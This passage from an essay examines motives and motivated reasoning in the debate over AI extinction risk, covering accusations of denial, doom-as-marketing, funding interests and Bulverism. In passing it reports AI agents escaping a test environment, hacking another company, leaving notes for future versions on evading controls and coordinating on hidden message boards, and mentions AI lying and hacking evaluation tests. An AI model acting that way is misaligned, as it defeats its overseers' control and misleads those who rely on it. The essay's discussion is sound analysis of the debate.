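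PauseAI's last example, the space shuttle Challenger, is a better example of material interest than of normalcy bias. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, warned in 1986 that the shuttle would blow up, and PauseAI says that none of his managers wanted to believe it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the company's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer, NASA.

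### "Deniers" after the rogue-agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The journalist Casey Newton wrote about the public reaction in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He had posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls. The hostility of the replies surprised him. Some users called the attack a marketing stunt. Others argued that there was nothing to worry about because a program has no intentions, or that the agents were only reproducing hacker stories from their training data.

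Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved, all of which would make poor advertising. He added that a company whose data is being stolen will not much care whether the thief is sentient. He thinks all three arguments appeal to people because they are "invitations to stop thinking about AI", and he asks who would want to think about cyberattacks, bioweapons and job losses if they didn't have to. Newton also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so he may have an interest of his own.

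His answers are good, but his diagnosis is too broad. None of the three arguments involves denying that the attack happened. The second and third are claims about why the agents behaved as they did, and someone could hold either while wanting much stricter controls on AI companies.

By September the label had appeared in a headline in *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, lists the reports that had come out since July. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents had also hacked other companies, and OpenAI had confirmed further attacks by its own. Outside investigators had found that about 1,200 agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack on message boards they had secretly built. Futrelle had expected progressive critics of AI to amplify these reports. Instead, many "simply shrugged the reports off" as marketing, and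 some dismissed Coxon's resignation as a publicity stunt. Futrelle points out that nobody explained how an employee who attacks his company as he quits could be marketing it.

The objection is strong in Coxon's case, but people can believe a bad explanation without being in denial. Many of these critics had watched technology companies exaggerate for years, and PauseAI itself grants that "companies often lie". Distrust learned that way would lead them to dismiss the warnings just as denial would. Futrelle also writes approvingly of sceptics who doubted that rogue agents were months away from taking over the world, but who saw that criminals could direct a similar swarm at government websites or water plants. He evidently doesn't regard disbelief in an AI takeover alone as denial. The word "denial" fits people who refused to look at the incidents better than people who looked and still doubted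 that AI will cause extinction.

### The comparison with climate denial

Newton compares the marketing theory to the claim that climate scientists are "in it for the money". The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman develops the comparison at length in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He recalls how climate deniers first said the planet wasn't warming, then that humans weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and then that fixing it would cost too much. He accuses his own side, the political left, of retreating in the same way on AI, saying first that it only imitated, then that it could never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that it was all a bubble.

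Such a retreat can be a sign of motivated reasoning. If a person's reasons keep failing but their conclusion never changes, the conclusion probably did not depend on those reasons. But this applies only when the same person makes each retreat. Bregman's sequence combines Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender, *The New Yorker* and people who call AI a financial bubble, and a group can seem to keep changing its argument even when no member has changed theirs. His sequence is also about AI's abilities and profits, not about whether AI could kill everyone.

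Calling someone a climate denier assumes that the experts agree. Nearly all climate scientists do agree that humans are warming the planet, and they reached that view by measuring the thing in dispute. AI experts have no such agreement about extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in *Time*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% within the next decade. In *AI going rogue?*, a scholarly review, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) question the assumptions behind such estimates and want attention to shift from the worst possible outcome to how societies use AI.

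Bregman presents a chart of the length of coding tasks AI can complete by itself as the counterpart to the graph of rising carbon dioxide. The chart shows a real and steep rise in ability, but no comparable measurements show how likely AI is to escape control and kill everyone. Bregman also cites independent academics who own no shares in AI companies and have brought their forecasts forward, but he is describing when they expect powerful AI to arrive, not a shared estimate of extinction risk.

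The comparison with climate denial is fairer for narrower claims. AI's abilities have grown very fast, and AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. Rejecting either fact would be much like rejecting the temperature record.

### Pay, equity and silence at work

Money could lead people who build AI to play down the danger in two ways. An employee whose salary and shares depend on the company's growth might feel that the idea of catastrophe threatens their plans, start asking whether the critics are alarmists instead of whether they are right, and come to sincerely believe that the work is safe. Another employee might be worried but hide it because managers or the press office would object. Both sound equally reassuring to an outsider, but only the first is engaged in motivated reasoning.

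There is better evidence that people in AI keep quiet about their concerns. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* (Angus, 2026) quotes a post by Coxon that describes a milder form of this silence. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. If he is right, some of the people who seem most relaxed about AI are not in denial.

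Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, giving up money to speak. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, however, so he has a financial interest in the industry. The prospect of shares did not keep him quiet, but we can't tell from his case how many others it did. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He was concerned about the pressure to race, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead.

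If a large financial stake in AI made people dismiss the risk, the leaders of AI companies should dismiss it most firmly, but several do not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a technology blog. Hubinger gave his estimate while working for Anthropic. Critics can answer that warnings are profitable too, but then financial interest doesn't predict which side a person will take.

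A more careful version of the argument is that money affects what people who believe in the risk think they are justified in doing about it. Amodei agreed, then set out a plan to keep building. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that many people at AI companies have found justifications for working on a technology they themselves think is dangerous. This would explain how someone can put the chance of extinction above 10% and keep working on AI, but not why anyone puts the chance near zero.

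### What the dismissers believe

Marcus thinks nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030. He accepts that AI carries many real risks, defends Coxon against attacks on his character, and believes that at least some AI companies are sincerely afraid. He thinks their sincerity shows only what they believe, because being an expert in building AI does not make someone an expert in how the rest of the world works.

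Marcus argues that for AI to wipe out humanity, machines would have to be trying to take over, which he does not believe of present systems or any that will exist soon. They would also have to be superintelligent, which he expects eventually but not yet, and people would have to fail to unplug them. Even then, he says, someone has to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last human, and he has never seen the people who predict this explain it with any sophistication. He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars are fought. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

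*AI Risks* (2023) reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks believes the dangers of AI will not be sudden, and that there will therefore be time to change course.

Marcus does not seem to be avoiding bad news, since he writes that the help OpenAI and Anthropic have received could turn out to be among the worst mistakes in human history. Denial is even harder to attribute to the technology journalist Brian Merchant. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, while observing that the idea may help the movement against big tech. As a critic of the industry, he would find the idea convenient to believe. Someone who suspects denial could reply that corporate power is still less frightening than extinction, so even an angry critic may be choosing the milder fear. That is possible, but showing it would require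 evidence about Merchant in particular.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, says he dismissed AI risk for years because he believed critics who called AI a con and sounded reasonable. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought, "what a waste of talent". He describes trusting the wrong people, which is different from being in denial. He now proposes judging the two camps by their records of prediction. That is sensible for claims about AI's abilities, but it helps less with the prediction of extinction, which has not yet been tested.

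### Telling denial from disagreement

A person who holds beliefs like those of Marcus and Brooks can say in advance what would count against those beliefs. Agents broke into another company and OpenAI failed to notice for days, which is weak evidence against the belief that dangers come slowly enough for people to react. An AI that kept running on outside computers despite a determined effort to stop it would be strong evidence against the belief that people can always unplug a dangerous system. The strongest evidence would be a detailed account of how a superintelligence could kill everyone, which critics believe nobody can give, if military and public health experts could find no way to block the plan.

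The change of mind can be small. Suppose a critic puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and judges that an incident like the Hugging Face attack is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. She should move to about 3%, and she would still say that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks for little more than this in his post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He notes that AI systems have already lied to people in pursuit of goals and hacked the tests meant to evaluate them. He thinks that even people who reject Yudkowsky's full argument "ought to be updating" toward it.

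A critic who makes that small move is disagreeing rather than denying. Denial is more likely when someone names a test, sees an AI meet it and doesn't change their view at all, or when they refuse to read the incident reports. Another sign would be believing an AI company's good news while dismissing all its bad news as marketing, since someone who distrusts the company should doubt both.

These smaller observations matter because the decisive one may come too late to be of use, as Irving warns in the essay's title. They may also become rarer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, is not sure that people will get another warning as clear, since future swarms could hide their activity better. The lack of decisive evidence also makes the people who give the warnings hard to prove wrong, because each year without a catastrophe fits Irving's view as well as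 Marcus's. Coxon did name a date, but he wrote only that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so an uneventful 2030 would not prove him wrong.

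## The claim that people who warn of AI risk are driven by fear, status or money

People who reject the warnings about AI have theories about the motives of those who give them. Theories about the motives of AI researchers are older than the debate over extinction. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, then the main funder of British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research. The Council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In the survey, Lighthill repeated a suggestion that men build robots because they cannot give birth.

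### Lighthill's remark about childbirth

Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called Building Robots. He saw promise in the first two and very little in the third. Before judging the results of robot building, he asked why it was so popular. One reason he gave was the public's old fascination with artificial people, from the medieval homunculus to *Frankenstein*. He also mentioned "incidentally" an argument that men work hard at creative pursuits, including pure science, to compensate for being unable to bear children. If that were true, he wrote, building robots might be "the ideal compensation". His only evidence was that researchers designed most robots to play games, do puzzles and build towers of bricks, as in a child's world seen by a man.

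He called this a "highly uncertain hypothesis" and gave the robot builders' answer himself, which was that robots in their infancy can only do childish things. But he still concluded, "tentatively but perhaps quite wrongly", that the relationship between a robot and its builder is "pseudo-maternal". His case against the work doesn't depend on the passage on childbirth. He found the work's results disappointing, and he thought that general-purpose programs would keep running into the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as its store of knowledge grows.

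Of the four people whose replies appeared with the survey, only the psychologist Stuart Sutherland answered the remark. He wrote that it might or might not be true, but that a scientist's unconscious motives have "nothing whatever to do with" the scientific value of the work. He added that the remark would not have mattered if Lighthill had also examined the scientific reasons for building robots. One such reason, he wrote, is that a machine that takes its input directly from the world exposes problems that people otherwise solve for it without noticing, such as how messy most visual images are.

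Roger Needham, who largely agreed with Lighthill, ignored his childbirth theory, as did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Donald Michie and the American AI pioneer John McCarthy. Michie did open his reply with a 1953 passage in which M. V. Wilkes wrote that many people unconsciously want to believe a machine can be more than a machine, while others passionately deny that machines could ever think. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific aim, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application or any brain. He also conceded that AI research had been "only moderately successful" so far.

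Lighthill also made an early version of the charge about money. He wrote that where military agencies pay for research, scientists commonly avoid disagreeing in public, hoping that science as a whole will get more funds. Someone could check that by comparing what the scientists said in public and in private. It is much harder to see what evidence would count against the theory about childbirth.

### Fear as projection

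Lighthill's theory was about why men build intelligent machines. A more common theory today is that people who fear these machines are projecting their own impulses onto them. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI catastrophe give machines the psychology of an alpha male, although the ability to solve problems does not bring a wish to dominate. He found it telling that so few people who predict AI's future imagine it developing along female lines, able to solve problems without wanting to wipe people out.

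In *Scientific American* in 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want dominance because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in social groups. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would have no such drive unless someone built it in. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that technology executives find this easy to imagine because their own companies behave the same way, pursuing growth with no sense of when to stop.

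The theory is attractive because it explains both why people fear AI and why they fear the kind of machine they do. They imagine one that is ambitious, tireless and indifferent to whoever is in its way, and many of them come from an industry that admires those qualities.

Pinker, LeCun and Zador combine this diagnosis with an argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. The best-known case for the danger relies on Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whether or not it desires power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has no pride or wish to rule, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If Bostrom and Russell are wrong, there is a flaw in this reasoning, and examining the temperament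 of the people who find it convincing doesn't help to find that flaw.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He says researchers speak of its "goals" because doing so predicts its behaviour well. In his view, people who predict catastrophe then treat this figure of speech as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a serious objection, and it doesn't depend on a theory about anyone's psychology. The likely answer is that a chess program reliably defends its king without having inner wishes. The danger depends on how consistently AI agents will pursue something, whether or not "goal" is the right word for it. Seymour also says that a model has no "active persistence over time", which fits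 a chatbot better than it fits the OpenAI agent that reportedly left notes for future versions of itself.

Chiang's version even gives the warnings some support. If a company can do great harm by pursuing one aim, though few of its employees mean harm, then something can be dangerous without being hostile.

The projection theory also has trouble explaining why some people's expectations changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people predicting catastrophe, began by trying to create superintelligence. Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that the young Yudkowsky expected machines to fill "the stars with fun and wonder". He presumably had much the same character then, so projecting it onto machines would not explain why his prediction changed. Also, not everyone who expects AI to displace humanity fears it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the technique by which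 AI systems learn from rewards, told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He has also said that AI could displace us from existence and that we should not resist.

### Status and religion

Another theory is that people warn about AI because they are anxious about their status. People whose standing depends on being clever have the most to lose from a cleverer machine, so a fall in their own rank may feel to them like the end of the world. Experts rarely mention status anxiety when they set out why they disagree about AI, though few people would volunteer such a motive. More seriously, Turing used pride in one's intellect to explain why people *doubt* that machines can think. If pride can explain both doubt and alarm, it does not predict which of them a proud person will feel. The theory also fits fears about work better than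 fears about extinction, since a mathematician can dread becoming unnecessary without imagining that everyone will die.

The opposite theory is that people gain status by warning. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous "because being dangerous makes them important". The science writer Philip Ball has a related explanation for why people who build AI warn about it. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose technologies nobody else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe the myth. The idea that their technology could end the world flatters them by implying that they have built something very powerful.

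This claim probably describes some people, especially those who took up the subject once it could get them on television. It fits earlier years less well, when admitting to worry could harm a researcher's career. Almost any strong public position can also make its holder feel important. Messer says he has "not heard anyone else make plainly" the theory he presents, and by his own standard readers could suspect his motives too.

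Others compare belief in an AI catastrophe to religion. The comparison works best as a claim about where the belief came from. Before there was much AI to observe, a small community in the San Francisco Bay Area had founding texts, converts and a story about a coming power that would either save or destroy everyone. The journalist Claire Lehmann (2026) says in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that science fiction rather than engineering informed the story. If people took up the belief because the story was satisfying, they might keep it whatever AI turned out to do.

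Warnings about AI do resemble religious prophecy, but so do hopes for it. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot starts from the dream that technology will mend a broken world, extend the life of the mortal body and free the mind from matter. Thelot finds that dream in the work of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to a paradise. A religious temperament might explain why someone expects AI to transform everything, but it would not explain why Kurzweil expects paradise and Yudkowsky expects ruin. People can also describe a real danger in religious terms, as those who warned about nuclear war did when they spoke of judgement and the end of the world.

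Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* takes its title from an early-1960s story by Arthur C. Clarke, in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious. One researcher asks whether the new mind will be friendly, and another answers with "a certain grim satisfaction". But the article mainly objects to the effect of warnings about AI. Just as depictions of the horrors of war can ennoble it, predictions of an AI catastrophe can make the technology seem inevitable, which a company selling AI might well welcome.

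### Doom as a sales pitch

The idea that warnings of doom help sell AI products was already familiar in 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes a *Los Angeles Times* column in which Merchant wrote that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the point about Anthropic, observing that companies like it regularly warn of AI's dangers and then take in tens of billions of dollars.

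Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". When people inside AI companies say their product might wipe out humanity, Seymour takes them to be claiming that their work is as important as work can be and deserves unprecedented investment. The danger also becomes a reason to build the technology, on the argument that if conscientious people don't develop it with proper restraints, worse people will develop it without restraints.

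This version of the claim can hold even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Seymour does not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allows that people may have reached their conclusions about extinction in good faith, but says that others with different intentions are exploiting them. Ball mostly discusses why the public listens. He finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher's resignation set off a panic over claims that others had made for years. He says journalists asked too little about where the claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

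The strongest form of the theory is about selection among views. Views that make AI sound powerful attract investment and attention, whatever led people to hold them. This could well explain why the idea that AI could cause human extinction is so prominent, but the same selection would make it just as prominent if it were true.

Messer's version is much cruder. He says everyone who tells the story of AI risk is selling something, and that the story has changed. In his account, they warned about jobs from about 2013 to 2023, and when the jobs did not disappear, they switched "somewhere in late 2023" to superintelligence and extinction. Messer cites good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the autumn of 2026, including a paper by Anthropic's own economists, who found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But low unemployment is not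 evidence about whether a future system could escape control. Messer also has something to sell, since he co-founded Collective[i], which makes AI software for sales teams. He promises readers the "most magical" period any human generation has lived through.

### Warnings that came before the product

Messer's dates are wrong. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Ball, who agrees with Messer that AI will not cause extinction, points out that Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and that Stephen Hawking regularly warned about AI. The best-known public statement on the subject also came before late 2023. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CIO Dive reported that more than 300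 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Neither Turing nor Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was selling an AI product, so their early warnings are strong evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the danger as advertising. They are weaker evidence against Seymour, who uses this history in his own argument. He notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The fear therefore came before the company's products and helped to create them. A company founded this way could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still profit from that belief.

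Some people who warn of AI risk have also given up jobs or shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that helped create modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Ball reports that in September 2026 Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction "not unreasonable". Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic. Neither man had a product to promote by then, but both gained a large audience, so their cases are better evidence against a financial motive than against a wish for attention.

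If warning of doom helped sell AI, company leaders should also be eager to do it. In September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on television whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is extreme, complains that Amodei changed the subject. That looks more like a chief executive avoiding an awkward question than one promoting his product.

The computer scientist Cal Newport finds it strange that a company would advertise by frightening people. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report in which it worries that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He means this as a criticism of companies like Anthropic, but the example also shows why frightening people is normally bad for business, since Ford would sell fewer trucks.

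The sales-pitch theory therefore requires investors to believe that AI is powerful but disregard the warnings of danger, since an investor who really expected everyone to die would have no use for the returns. Some investors may do this. Other people have believed the warnings and turned against the companies. *Current Affairs*' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states its conclusion in its title. *Jacobin* published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) eight days before Seymour's piece. Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

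### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The offering raised more than $81 billion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the Center (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

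The same organisation had published the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. At that time a sceptic could reasonably say that the people warning about AI and the people selling it were on the same list. Three years later, just before the largest stock market offering ever, the Center was campaigning against the company that talked most about safety. That is hard to explain if its warnings were meant to serve the industry.

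The signatories include people who accept the danger of extinction and people who reject it. Geoffrey Irving, who thinks extinction is about as likely as not, signed, and so did Gary Marcus, who sees no reason to worry about it this decade. Other signatories include Pinker, Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement about Anthropic isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, because they disagree about that. It does show that whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether to trust the company that says so, and a person could share Seymour's suspicion of Anthropic while believing all of its warnings.

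Soares gave his own reasons the next day, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is not sure whether that justifies building a technology that threatens everyone's life, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one, which is to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

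The Center's campaign also attributes motives. It accuses Anthropic of a strategy, using safety branding to court investors, much as David Sacks accused the company of a strategy in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, described something closer to motivated reasoning: "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The Center's more useful charges, listed in Constantin (2026), *'Not a safe AI company'*, are about conduct. The Center says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anyone can check these claims against documents without knowing Anthropic's motives, such as whether it dropped the commitments out of greed or because it feared that a pause would hand the lead to a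 less careful rival.

Some signatories also have interests at stake. Verdon, Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf help run other technology companies, and they could benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

### Who pays for the warnings

Safety organisations depend on money too, largely from donors who are worried about AI. Critics often make this point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. In one online debate a critic put their salaries at $600,000 and $235,000 a year. The critic argued that donations would probably dry up if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was very low. Their experience is also so specialised that they might struggle to find similar work, whereas an engineer who builds AI could easily move to making it safer.

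Defenders reply that the two could earn as much or more elsewhere. This is a fair answer for Soares, who was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, since AI companies pay senior researchers very well. But it doesn't rule out money as a motive. Few nonprofit researchers in other fields earn close to these sums, and someone who could earn more elsewhere may still not want to lose the job they have.

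Yudkowsky replies that he has already changed MIRI's purpose twice. MIRI began as a project to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In 2001 he decided that making such a system safe might be a separate problem, and he told the main donor, who had been funding the effort to build it quickly. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. The first change is good evidence that he would risk his funding for a conclusion. The second is weaker evidence, because worried donors might well welcome a more alarming message. He has also received a gift of cryptocurrency that was meant, as he understood it, partly to leave him freer to change his mind.

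A co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all valuable work, defended Yudkowsky in that debate despite having an obvious stake in the other side. He called the claim that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views "very weak", and admitted that he stood to profit far more from his own. He said he had been sceptical of AI risk for years before he started the company, and that people's social circles influence them more than money does. Yudkowsky's defence relies on the same kind of evidence, so anyone who accepts it for one of them should accept it for the other.

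Many people who warn about AI also like technology and say they would prefer to be wrong. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence before he feared it, Hinton spent his career on the research that led to modern AI, and Jack Clark calls himself a technology optimist. If they are right about the danger, they lose the future they hoped for, and perhaps their lives, so they are unlikely to want a catastrophe. But a person can dread an outcome and still enjoy having foreseen it. Someone who hopes to be wrong should be glad to hear a strong objection or see a safety method work, and should lower their estimate of the danger, while a person who mainly wants to have been right will find a reason to dismiss the good news.

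## When a person's motive bears on whether their claim is true

In *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis credits Bulverism to an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that he need never refute anyone. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what led to the mistake.

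Lewis wrote the essay in the 1940s against Freudians, who traced beliefs to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to economic class. He asked them whether all thoughts are tainted or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought false. If every thought is tainted and the taint discredits it, then Freudian and Marxist theories are discredited too. If the taint doesn't discredit a thought, Freudians and Marxists can't use it to dismiss anyone else's beliefs. The remaining possibility is the ordinary view that only some beliefs are tainted, and then someone has to find out which.

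Studying a person's wishes can't settle whether their belief is true, because some of the things people wish for are true. Lewis imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can only check by working through the sum themselves. If the arithmetic is right, his state of mind is irrelevant. His wish to be rich may explain a mistake, but only after somebody has found one.

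He adds that both sides can argue as Bulver does. A comfortable Victorian parson had a motive for telling poor workers that heaven would reward them, and a modern man has a motive for believing that nobody will judge him. Both men would have these motives whether Christianity was true or false. Similarly, in the AI dispute, a company has a financial reason to call its product safe, and an illustrator has a reason to call AI art worthless, whether or not those claims are true.

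Philosophers call judging a belief only by where it came from the genetic fallacy. People can commit it when they accept a belief as well as when they reject one, for example by calling an argument sound because they admire its author. Bulverism is a narrower form in which the person also assumes from the start that the belief is wrong.

The American historian Clarence Carson defended Lewis's rule four decades later in *Evading The Issue* (1984). He grants that wishes, extreme heat or a rattlesnake bite can spoil a person's thinking, but says that reasoning is how we remove such distortions. Someone who decides what matters most in life while a Bengal tiger is loose nearby can reconsider the question somewhere safe. Anyone who doubts what Bulver's father said about triangles can try to draw one that contradicts it.

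Anyone can check a claim about a triangle by drawing one, but nobody can quickly check whether a future AI system will escape human control, and most people will never see what a laboratory's staff have seen its models do. Lewis's example depends on access to the accounts. If a man who wants a loan says he has plenty in the bank but won't show his statements, the lender would be foolish to ignore his motive for saying so.

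### Beliefs that would have arisen anyway

Lewis distinguished reasons, which support a belief, from ordinary causes, which are mindless events that can produce things other than beliefs. He conceded that a belief is worthless if ordinary causes alone can explain it, a point his defenders tend to pass over.

This is the principle behind what philosophers call a debunking argument. The debunker claims that some process produced a belief and would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that the believer therefore has no good reason to hold it. A successful debunking argument removes support from a belief without showing that the belief is false. Similarly, if a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no reason to think that the room is at 20 degrees or that it is at some other temperature, and a person who has a second, working thermometer can ignore the first.

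It is also easy to mistake a good reason for a mere cause. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also his evidence for it. "You only think AI is dangerous because you work at Anthropic" has the same ambiguity. The job may have surrounded the employee with frightened colleagues, or it may have let the employee see models behave dangerously. Only the first would debunk the belief, and a critic who just mentions the job hasn't said which it was.

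In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi raises a sceptical challenge to beliefs that other people scrutinise but that do the individual almost no harm if they are wrong. His debunking argument needs no theory about any one person's feelings. It starts from the observation that most voters have little incentive to be well informed, and from findings that political knowledge seems to make partisans' reasoning more biased.

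Many opinions about AI have both features. A professor who wrongly tells her friends that chatbots are useless loses very little, and she might lose some of their respect by saying the opposite. The same is true of someone who agrees with friends who all expect AI to end the world. A hospital manager deciding whether to let AI read scans will face the consequences of a mistake, so the challenge applies less to her conclusion. It does apply to many people who accuse others of bias, since they usually lose nothing by guessing wrong about a stranger's motives.

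### Testimony and arguments that others can check

Courts, journals and regulators commit no fallacy when they ask about conflicts of interest, because they often have to rely on someone's word or judgement, and an interest makes it less reliable. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) that everybody is in this position. He notes that we can't believe everything we hear, because people contradict each other, and we can't investigate it all ourselves. Judging a source to be biased is a quick way to decide what to set aside.

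In his view, a biased person tends to form beliefs unreliably on some question, which makes error more likely but not certain, so the right response is to put less confidence in what they report.

One of his examples, taken from the philosopher David Christensen, is a music contest for high-school students. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, but on Christensen's view your reason has to be independent of your own verdict on the music. If you could discount him just because you thought Kirsten played better, you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you.

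Christensen's rule and Lewis's apply to different tasks, although they seem opposed. Lewis wanted people to show that an opponent is wrong before discussing motives, while Christensen wants the case for bias to stand up without assuming that the opponent is wrong. Lewis's rule suits someone explaining an error, who has to find the error first. Christensen's suits someone deciding how much to trust a report, who may learn that a witness took a bribe before learning what happened. Both rules forbid Bulver's method of treating the disagreement itself as proof of the opponent's bias.

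Suppose Aksel's father turns out to be a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that counteracts the bias, and says people rarely look for such factors in those who disagree with them. Working at an AI company is a reason for suspicion, but it is also a source of knowledge. Todd found company leaders' forecasts more accurate than the public's, so a reader who had ignored them because the leaders held shares would have been worse informed.

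Motive matters much less when a speaker offers something that others can check. If a mathematician publishes a proof and a computer verifies each step, it makes no difference whether she wanted fame or owned stock in the company whose model found it. The same is true of a test that outsiders can run. Until one of them does, readers have only the company's word for its model's score, so the company's interest in a high score is relevant.

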